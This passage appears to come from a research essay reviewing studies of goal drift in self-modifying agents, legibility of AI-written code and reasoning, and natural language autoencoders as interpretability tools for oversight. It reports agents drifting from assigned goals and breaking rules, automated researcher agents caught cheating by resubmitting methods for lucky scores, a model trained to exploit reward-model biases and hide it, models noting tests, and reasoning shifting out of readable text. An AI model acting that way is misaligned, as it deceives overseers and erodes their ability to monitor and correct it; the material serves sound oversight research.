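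Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. Over five rounds, its prompt included more and more of these experiences. The version with the largest fall went from using the tool on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the version without the tool-use training fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%.

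Some of this is probably noise, since the accuracy of another trained version fell to 43.3%, rose to 52.2% and fell again to 44.6% in successive rounds. Tool use is also more a habit than a goal. A model whose goal was to answer correctly and efficiently could have learned from easy problems the wrong rule for when to use the tool, without any change in its goal.

In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents decided whether to collude, which was rewarded only if enough of them took part. Collusion spread over three rounds when two or four participants were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. Whether the same training against collusion remained effective therefore depended on what the environment rewarded.

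Agents can also pick up drift from a predecessor. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated hedge fund in which the agent has to maximise profit while messages urge it to cut emissions instead. They measured drift as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and T is the total. If all the money is invested, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks.

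Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones, so they seem to have known the goal but failed to carry it out. All the models inherited the same single history, and results varied a lot between runs.

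The hedge fund example comes from Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), which found evidence that agents drift from their goals partly because they increasingly copy patterns from earlier in a long context. If so, the records a self-improving agent keeps for its successors could pass on bad habits as well as useful lessons.

Copying doesn't account for all drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to break rules in their instructions that conflicted with the model's own values, such as a rule that put efficiency above security. Unlike random error, this drift is consistently away from the agent's instructions and towards the values it learned in training. Whether the agent's goal survived depends on whether a person counts the instructions or the learned values as the goal.

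### The ratchet experiment

If changes to text are to blame, restoring the old text should help. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an agent with two editable parts, a description of its character and a memory. The original description made the agent careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one made it brief and decisive. After the agent had accumulated memories while using the edited description, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

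A second model used scales from 1 to 7 to score the agent's answers to five business problems, such as whether to release a hastily tested software fix.

| Description | Memories | Match with the edited style | Match with its current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is the share of a change that remains after someone reverses its visible part. Zero means a complete return to the original behaviour, and one means that the reversal had no effect. Here it is

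H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

so about two thirds of the change in style remained.

Tallam calls this a narrow proof of concept, and the experiment used one model family and one judge. The figure is also fragile, because with five tasks, a one-point change on one task moves the ratio by 0.04. Both edited conditions reached the top of the scale, so the full change may have been larger than the experiment could measure.

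A bigger problem is that the memories came from messages in which a user said the team hated long analysis and wanted the most likely answer and a next step. An agent that remembers this has a good reason to be brief, whatever its description says. The experiment needed a fifth condition in which the agent received the same messages but kept its original description throughout. If that agent also scored about 5.4, the user's stated preferences would explain the result, and the temporary edit to the description would have had no lasting effect of its own.

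In either case, someone who checks only the restored description would wrongly conclude that the agent was back to normal. But the experiment was designed to keep the memories, so it doesn't show that the change was irreversible.

### The Goal Drift Index

In these experiments, researchers had to choose a specific behaviour to watch. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a general warning signal called the Goal Drift Index (GDI), which compares a system's current answers with its original ones:

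GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

- The semantic part converts the two answers into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, and calculates (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
- The distributional part measures how far a collection of recent answers has moved from the original collection.
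- The structural part covers features such as length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code.
- The lexical part compares how often each word appears.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgements of which answers had drifted substantially. They set the alarm threshold at 0.44 and tested the index on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model received feedback on its answer and a prompt to improve it.

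| Task type (63 tasks each) | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average GDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| School mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The system also checked for violations of explicit rules, such as not inventing facts. It recorded none in code or mathematics and 170 in the truthfulness tasks, 91 of which were fabrications.

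All four parts of the index measure outputs, not goals, so a reversed conclusion could score far lower than a new layout. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an adviser's answer changes from "the bridge is safe" to "the bridge is not safe" in the middle of a long report. Each part might be about 0.02, for a GDI of 0.02. If the adviser instead turns the report into a bulleted list without changing its conclusions, the parts might be 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 in the order of the formula, for a GDI of 0.26. Correcting a bad answer also raises the index, because the reference point is the first answer, even if it was wrong.

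The experiment wasn't a strong test of self-modification either, because the weights stayed fixed and each cycle changed only the prompt for one task. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so nobody knows whether they reduced drift. Some of the paper's basic figures are also inconsistent. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another, and describes the calibration set as both 6 tasks and 18. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index may miss a problem already present in the original system. The index could still be an easy way to decide which answers a person should read.

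### Changes to the weights

Deleting a memory removes its influence on a frozen model, but there is no comparable way to delete what a model has learned through changes to its weights. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that learned changes may be spread across a model's parameters and affect behaviour well beyond the tasks that caused them. It treats preserving safety over successive updates as an open problem.

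Shao and colleagues made the longest series of measurements. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. Every ten steps, they measured the share of safe responses to harmful requests. This share tended to fall as training went on, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting level.

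The trend is worrying, but self-modification may not be the cause. As *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes, ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. A fair comparison would train the same models for 200 steps on coding problems chosen by people. If safety fell just as much, the cause would be narrow training in general. Both models were also small and hadn't been through the usual post-training, so the results may not apply to a carefully trained model. Nor does a model that stops refusing necessarily have a new goal, since it may only have lost a habit.

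### Automated repair

Changing the weights can also remove bad behaviour, and AI systems can now find some of the methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

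Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents aimed to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve performance on one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

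The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did better than the untreated model in almost all simulated conversations. Improvements from optimising for only one benchmark didn't carry over.

However, the agents' repairs closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score in two of the runs on sycophancy. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

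Another test more closely resembled one AI system repairing its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, was 65% on a combined measure of the ten faults. The released model scored 72%.

Shao and colleagues' repair may have been weaker largely because they tried only one light treatment, while Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical fault. In terms of the accumulation model, the agents' results show that correction can be strong for faults that people can measure. Nobody has shown that such correction lasts, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a self-modifying system would go through.

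Faults without a good test are a harder problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then build the next system with false confidence in its safety. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this risk by choosing faults that already had benchmarks.

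### Separating a change of goal from noise

The experiments with frozen models show clearly that rule-following can change a great deal while the weights stay the same. The experiments that change the weights provide evidence of decline in small models and of repair in a single round, but they don't include a long series in which each new model trains the next. Neither group distinguishes well between a new goal, a lost skill and an unlucky set of test questions.

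A better experiment would start with many copies of one system and divide them into four groups. One group would modify itself and keep the changes that raised its score. A second would make the same number of changes but choose at random which to keep. A third would train for the same length of time on data chosen by people, and a fourth would stay unchanged and take the same tests. The fourth group would show how much scores vary by chance, and the other comparisons would separate the effects of selection from those of ordinary training.

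The tests should make the system choose between its assigned goal and something else, in new situations and with several different wordings. They also need to include enough choices to distinguish a real change from chance. If a system chooses its assigned goal 80% of the time, a test with 100 independent choices has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A drop to 70% in the next version would be less than two standard errors of the difference, which could easily be chance. With 400 choices per version, the same drop would be more than three standard errors.

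Researchers could then check whether descendants inherit a deviation. Suppose a version seems unusually willing to sacrifice privacy. Its descendants should share that tendency if it is real, but if the score was due to chance, descendants tested on new questions should on average be no different from other versions. Comparing the lineage with the root version would show how far the whole lineage had moved.

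Two further checks would help explain an inherited change. Researchers could directly order the system to pursue the original goal and give it step-by-step instructions. If it still couldn't, it would probably have lost a skill. They could also swap the weights between the old and new versions, leaving each version's scaffold and memory in place, as long as the parts still worked together. If the changed choices appeared wherever the new weights were used, including in new situations, and persisted after unrelated training, that would be much better evidence of a changed goal than any experiment has produced so far.

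## Do code and written reasoning stay readable?

Anyone who suspects that a system's goals have changed will probably start by reading its code and written reasoning. According to the selection argument, both will become harder to follow where nothing rewards clarity. The best measurements so far come from agents that repeatedly extend a program they wrote earlier. These agents don't edit themselves, but their task is much like the one a self-modifying agent faces at every step, which is to change code that an AI wrote and that only has to work.

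### How agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in the structure of code, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python must rewrite much of it almost immediately.

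The requirements describe only what the tool should do, so each agent chooses its own internal design. The tests stay hidden. At every stage the agent sees the new requirements and the existing code but not its earlier conversation, so it has to understand its own program by reading it.

One of the two measures of decay relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function (a named block of code that does one job). This usually equals the number of yes-or-no decisions in the function plus one. A function that charges a library fine at a fixed daily rate contains no decisions, so its complexity is 1. If it also checks whether the borrower is a child and whether the fine has reached a maximum, its complexity is 3.

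Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Longer functions count for more:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and four functions that each have 25 lines and a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120, and the small ones have 3 × 5 = 15 each, or 60 together. Erosion is 120/180, or about 0.67.

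The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful programming. Both measures are plausible signs of poor legibility, but neither involves a person trying to follow the programs.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and found that erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Most of the added verbosity was duplication, which grew by 96%, while other wasteful patterns barely increased.

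In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth stage, the function had grown to 240 lines, and each of seven options had its own pair of nearly identical branches. The function had become less legible, but it was still translatable. The agents also struggled to keep their programs correct. None completed every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages.

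The same measurements on 473 open-source Python projects give a comparison with human work.

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Human code evidently decays too, though less often and more slowly than the agents' code. The difference in speed is hard to interpret, because each step for the agents is a whole new feature, while each step for the human projects is the gap between two randomly sampled changes. Many of the projects were also mature libraries whose maintainers had years to tidy them. A fairer comparison would give programmers the same 36 problems, with the tests hidden and no memory of the earlier stages.

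Telling the agents to write better code helped, but mostly at the start. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models that received such prompts, the code generally kept getting worse at about the same pace, so in the accumulation model a single instruction improves the starting point but adds little correction afterwards. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last.

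### A scaffold that grew without getting better

The scaffold of a coding agent can become more complicated without self-modification. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source scaffold, with the same model each time. Every release attempted 50 SWE-bench tasks twice. The success rate fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant trend and peaked at 39% among the earliest releases.

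Meanwhile the codebase grew substantially, and the agent used more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used nearly 668,000. The later releases started with longer instructions and needed 18% more exchanges with the model, each of which resends the whole conversation. One release raised token use by 52% while the success rate stayed at exactly 26%. It had passed all the project's automated tests, none of which measured token use.

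This was ordinary software development, and some of the growth came from features that the 50 tasks didn't need, such as support for other languages in the interface. Token use also measures cost, not readability. The study is still relevant to self-modification because it shows how easily a scaffold can become more complex when the tests check only whether it runs. An agent editing its own scaffold under similar tests would have no more reason to prevent this than the Qwen Code developers had.

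### Agents that kept to familiar forms

Other experiments suggest that language models tend to write conventional code. Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, let agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite parts of ABC, a program for designing digital circuits that has over 1.2 million lines of code. The agents kept a change if it compiled, preserved the circuits' logical function and improved the circuits. The final version did about 8.3% better than the starting version on a combined measure of area and delay.

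Yu and Ren report that the new code closely followed ABC's existing formatting, names and comments. They give only one example, a file from the seventh cycle whose header and help text are laid out like those in ABC's hand-written files. The agents had started with a human-written guide to the codebase, but they were not rewarded for matching its style, because the scores measured only the circuits. They probably matched it because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given.

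Code with familiar formatting can still contain unfamiliar logic, such as a threshold that nobody can explain. In this case the logic stayed fairly close to human ideas as well. The agents were good at adjusting rules that already had a precedent in ABC but failed more often when they attempted entirely new algorithms. That may be a limitation of the models of the time, and more capable agents might move further from the human original.

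In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They had language models alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The programs were written in a simple language for steering an agent around a grid. The researchers compared the programs' structure, ignoring details such as whether an instruction was to turn left or right.

The median chain of 300 changes contained about ten different structures. A traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program at each step, produced about 143. The models kept returning to structures they had already used, often alternating between two versions of a program.

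This resembles the restoring force in the accumulation model, with the language model's preferences as the reference point b. Those preferences currently come largely from human code. A successor trained mostly on machine-written code could return just as reliably to forms that people find strange. The force varied widely between language models. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225. Gurkan and colleagues measured repetition in a toy language, so their results bear on readability only indirectly.

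Searches that do select by score show some of the same repetition. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that improve programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. The most common edit was a change to a numerical setting. The best mathematical programs typically ended up a third longer than the originals, while the contest programs stayed about the same length.

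The absence of rapid decay in these runs is weaker evidence than 100 iterations per run would suggest, because most edits did not contribute to the best final program. That program had a median lineage of only six steps in mathematics and four in the contests. A study of accumulated damage should therefore count only the edits between a program and its first ancestor.

### Complexity feedback

Coding agents write code faster than people can review it, so any regular correction will probably have to be automatic. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, November 2026) tested a simple form of automatic correction. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a program measured the changed functions, listed those with a complexity above 6, and prompted the agent to bring them under the limit. A comparison group received equally frequent reminders without measurements.

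The tests used most of the SlopCodeBench problems and Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications. The table shows average erosion when agents received only reminders, and how it changed when they also received complexity measurements.

| Model | SlopCodeBench, reminders | Change | Commit0, reminders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
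| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

On SlopCodeBench, the feedback removed nearly all the erosion, and erosion stayed low at every stage. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reminders had already removed most of it. The feedback had a much smaller effect on a third benchmark, where agents updated large existing projects and had not written most of the code.

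Part of the improvement may be cosmetic. In the earlier example, an agent could reduce erosion from 0.67 to zero by splitting the 100-line function into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, although the program would make the same decisions. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that a program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench then remained. Total branching fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models, so the agents did simplify their programs somewhat.

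Splitting a function can help a reader if each piece does a recognisable job and has a sensible name. An erosion score would be the same whether the pieces had names like "apply_discount" or "part_2".

The feedback had no clear effect on correctness for any single model. In the pooled results on SlopCodeBench, agents that received feedback on both complexity and untested lines lost 1.7 percentage points of correctness, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1. A second analysis of the same runs found a small but statistically significant loss. Clearer structure may therefore reduce correctness, though only slightly compared with the change in erosion.

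### Choosing changes by reading them

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs new agents on benchmark tasks to decide which ones to build on. ELITE, the system Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, chooses improvements without using task scores. In each generation, the agent's underlying model proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then reads the seven resulting versions and judges which mechanisms work together, which overlap or conflict, and which are incomplete or needlessly complex. Finally, it writes a new agent that combines the compatible mechanisms, and automatic checks confirm that this agent runs.

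In one generation, for example, one version could now read a command's full output, and another reported whether the command had failed. ELITE put both features into the next agent. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the SWE-bench Pro tasks for selection, and neither system used the other two benchmarks for that purpose.

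| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE almost matched the Darwin Gödel Machine on the tasks that the older method had used for selection, and did better on other tasks. It took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks and relied on reading alone, the success rate on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the first agent's.

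A system that chooses changes this way benefits from readable code. If its program became so tangled that the model misjudged how the parts interact, the system would combine them badly and improve more slowly. But the code only has to be readable to a language model. Chapados and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own complexity limit, because ideas of clean code come from people and may not suit language models.

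### Reasoning trained only for its answer

A chain of thought is usually much easier to read than a model's activations, which makes it useful for supervision. Developers train much of this reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that meet some standard. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the program checks the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole output more likely, including whatever reasoning preceded the answer.

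Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. One attempt reads "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408". Another reads "340 68 408". Both earn the full reward, but if the developers also penalise length to save computing costs, the shorter one earns more. A reader can easily reconstruct the missing explanation here, but might not be able to in a proof with 200 steps.

But two things help keep a model's written reasoning readable. The model learned to write from human text, so its reasoning starts out in ordinary language. Written steps also help it solve problems that it can't solve at once, so it can't omit them all. Neither ensures that the text contains everything another reader would need.

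Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much less capable models could get from reasoning models' chains of thought. They collected about 84,000 chains from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. They gave two small models the first few percent of a chain, then progressively more, and recorded how often the small models finished the problem correctly. A chain's transfer utility is their average success rate across these lengths. A chain that skips important steps should score low, because the small models can't fill them in.

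The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer utility are in tension and report a correlation of −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth and third, respectively. The ranks of all 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The results show that a model can become very accurate without producing reasoning that others can use, but not that high accuracy generally makes reasoning less usable.

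Transfer utility has some relevance to oversight. On the mathematics problems, small models were better at spotting wrong answers when the reasoning came from models with high transfer utility. They scored 0.80 out of 1 on naturally occurring errors by Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 on those by GPT-OSS-120B. On the science questions, the advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning, probably because the small models lacked the facts to check it.

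Roytburg and colleagues also examined three reward models, programs that score outputs during training. The reward models' scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so training on them would do little to preserve it. As with ELITE, the readers were models, and people might find different chains easy or hard to follow.

The reasoning of the most capable models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this was true of GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessors.

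### Reasoning without text

A model could also stop writing most of its reasoning down. Current language models do much of their calculation in their activations before they choose each token. But the activations pass through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more successive steps than there are layers has to go through the written text at some point. Some experimental models instead feed their final activations back in as the next input, without turning them into a token. Long calculations could then take place without any text.

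The design is attractive because activations can carry much more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Training that rewards correct answers might well favour activations, and people would have to translate them to learn anything from them.

The 12 open models that Roytburg and colleagues tested in 2026 all wrote their reasoning as text. Proprietary models are harder to check, because most developers show users only a summary of the reasoning or none at all, and a summary can be readable even if the original is not. Reasoning could also become unreadable gradually. If training keeps shortening the text, a chain of thought might eventually contain only the steps that the model can't complete in its activations, and a supervisor would have to guess the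 rest.

### What developers would have to reward

Decay in code looks avoidable, given how much erosion fell when agents received regular measurements of it. But it is unclear whether a measurement would stay useful if systems were selected for scoring well on it. The agents in the feedback experiment already found that they could satisfy the limit by splitting functions. Over many generations, a self-modifying system that benefited from a low complexity score could become very good at lowering it in ways that don't help readers. The score would then be biased, like the instrument in the accumulation model.

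Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding legible reasoning, for example by checking whether a weaker model can continue from a partial chain of reasoning. Superficial changes would be less likely to pass this check, because the weaker model has to be able to use the text. But the two models might develop a private shorthand, as agents did in the communication games, especially if they belong to the same lineage.

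Occasional tests with human readers could reveal either problem. Researchers could plant a comparable fault in every tenth version of a self-modifying agent and time how long engineers new to the program took to find it. If the times rose while the automatic scores stayed level, the developers would know they were rewarding the wrong thing.

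## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words?

If models do more of their reasoning in activations and less in text, supervisors will have to translate the activations. Since May 2026, researchers have had a tool that translates activations into ordinary paragraphs and scores how much of the activation the text preserves. This score is not the share of a model's internal state that people can understand, though the two are easy to confuse.

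### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, the compressed form is a piece of text of at most about 500 tokens. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

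- The verbalizer (AV) receives one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description.
- The reconstructor (AR) reads only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation.

Similarly, when a witness describes a face to a police sketch artist, comparing the sketch with the face shows how much the description conveyed, so nobody has to decide in advance what a good description contains.

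For an activation h and a description z, the loss is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers calculate the error, L, by subtracting the estimate from the activation number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. Both the reconstructor and the verbalizer are trained to reduce L. The reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the verbalizer's description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

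The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the variance V, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean:

FVE = 1 − L / V

Suppose there are four activations of two numbers each: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, so V is 1. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.2) for the first activation, the squared error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. If the squared errors for the other three are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then L, the average over all four, is 0.3, and the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0.

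Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 before joint training and 0.6 to 0.8 afterward. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount.

### Why the descriptions stay readable

The loss does not require the text to be readable or related to what the activation represents, since any code that both parts share would work. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) kept rising.

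Two additions prevent this. Before the joint training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. Both parts train on these summaries first, so they start from ordinary English. During the joint training, a penalty discourages large departures from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow as training went on. But the quality of the writing declined steadily, and they think enough training would probably produce such a code. This fits the selection argument, since only something other than the score keeps the text readable.

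### What the descriptions reveal

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It ended the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, a house and cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

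With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one did not change the rhyme. The description evidently captured something that influences the rhyme, but the plan may also involve other layers or other positions in the text.

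Steering with a direction made from words can do more than make the model more likely to write those words, which might be all that adding a "mouse" direction does. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number under instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, although neither word names a number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

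Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

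The descriptions also mentioned that a task looked like a test when the model had not said so in its response. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. The percentages therefore depend on the number of positions sampled and don't measure how often the model recognised a test.

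The most demanding test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. It learned from invented documents that reward models share certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in under 3%.

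### What the descriptions get wrong

NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring positions was more likely to be true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

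Some of these errors are avoidable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

A more serious weakness concerns prediction, which is half of what makes structure human-interpretable. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Several activation-based methods, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect translation of them would not provide that information.

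### What the unexplained variance means

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, but that 30% is not necessarily impossible to put into words. Some of it may be noise that has no effect on what the model does. Some may be detail that would fit into a longer description, such as the exact position of every comma. The verbalizer may have left out something it could have learned to describe, or the reconstructor may have done a poor job with a good description. The model may also be using a concept that humans have no words for. The FVE cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

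Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose a distinction matters in one activation out of every 1,000, and leaving it out adds 0.5 to the squared error for that activation. If the total variance (V) is 1, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) falls from 0.7 to 0.6995. If the distinction were whether anyone is watching, it would matter far more to a supervisor than this small drop suggests.

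Results from real NLAs confirm that a higher FVE does not always mean more useful text. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs but did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions revealed. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and found that every test score improved in the first 100. After that, the descriptions became less informative about mathematics the model did without writing it out and about when a passage was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that material useful for rebuilding the activation had displaced material useful to an auditor.

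Even the variance that an NLA explains may include alien concepts. For example, the verbalizer might quote a sentence from the text that the model was processing. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model's early and middle layers, so it can compute the same unfamiliar distinction from that sentence. The FVE would then be high, although the description would not state the distinction. NLAs do quote part of their source text, though they cannot copy all of a text that is longer than the description.

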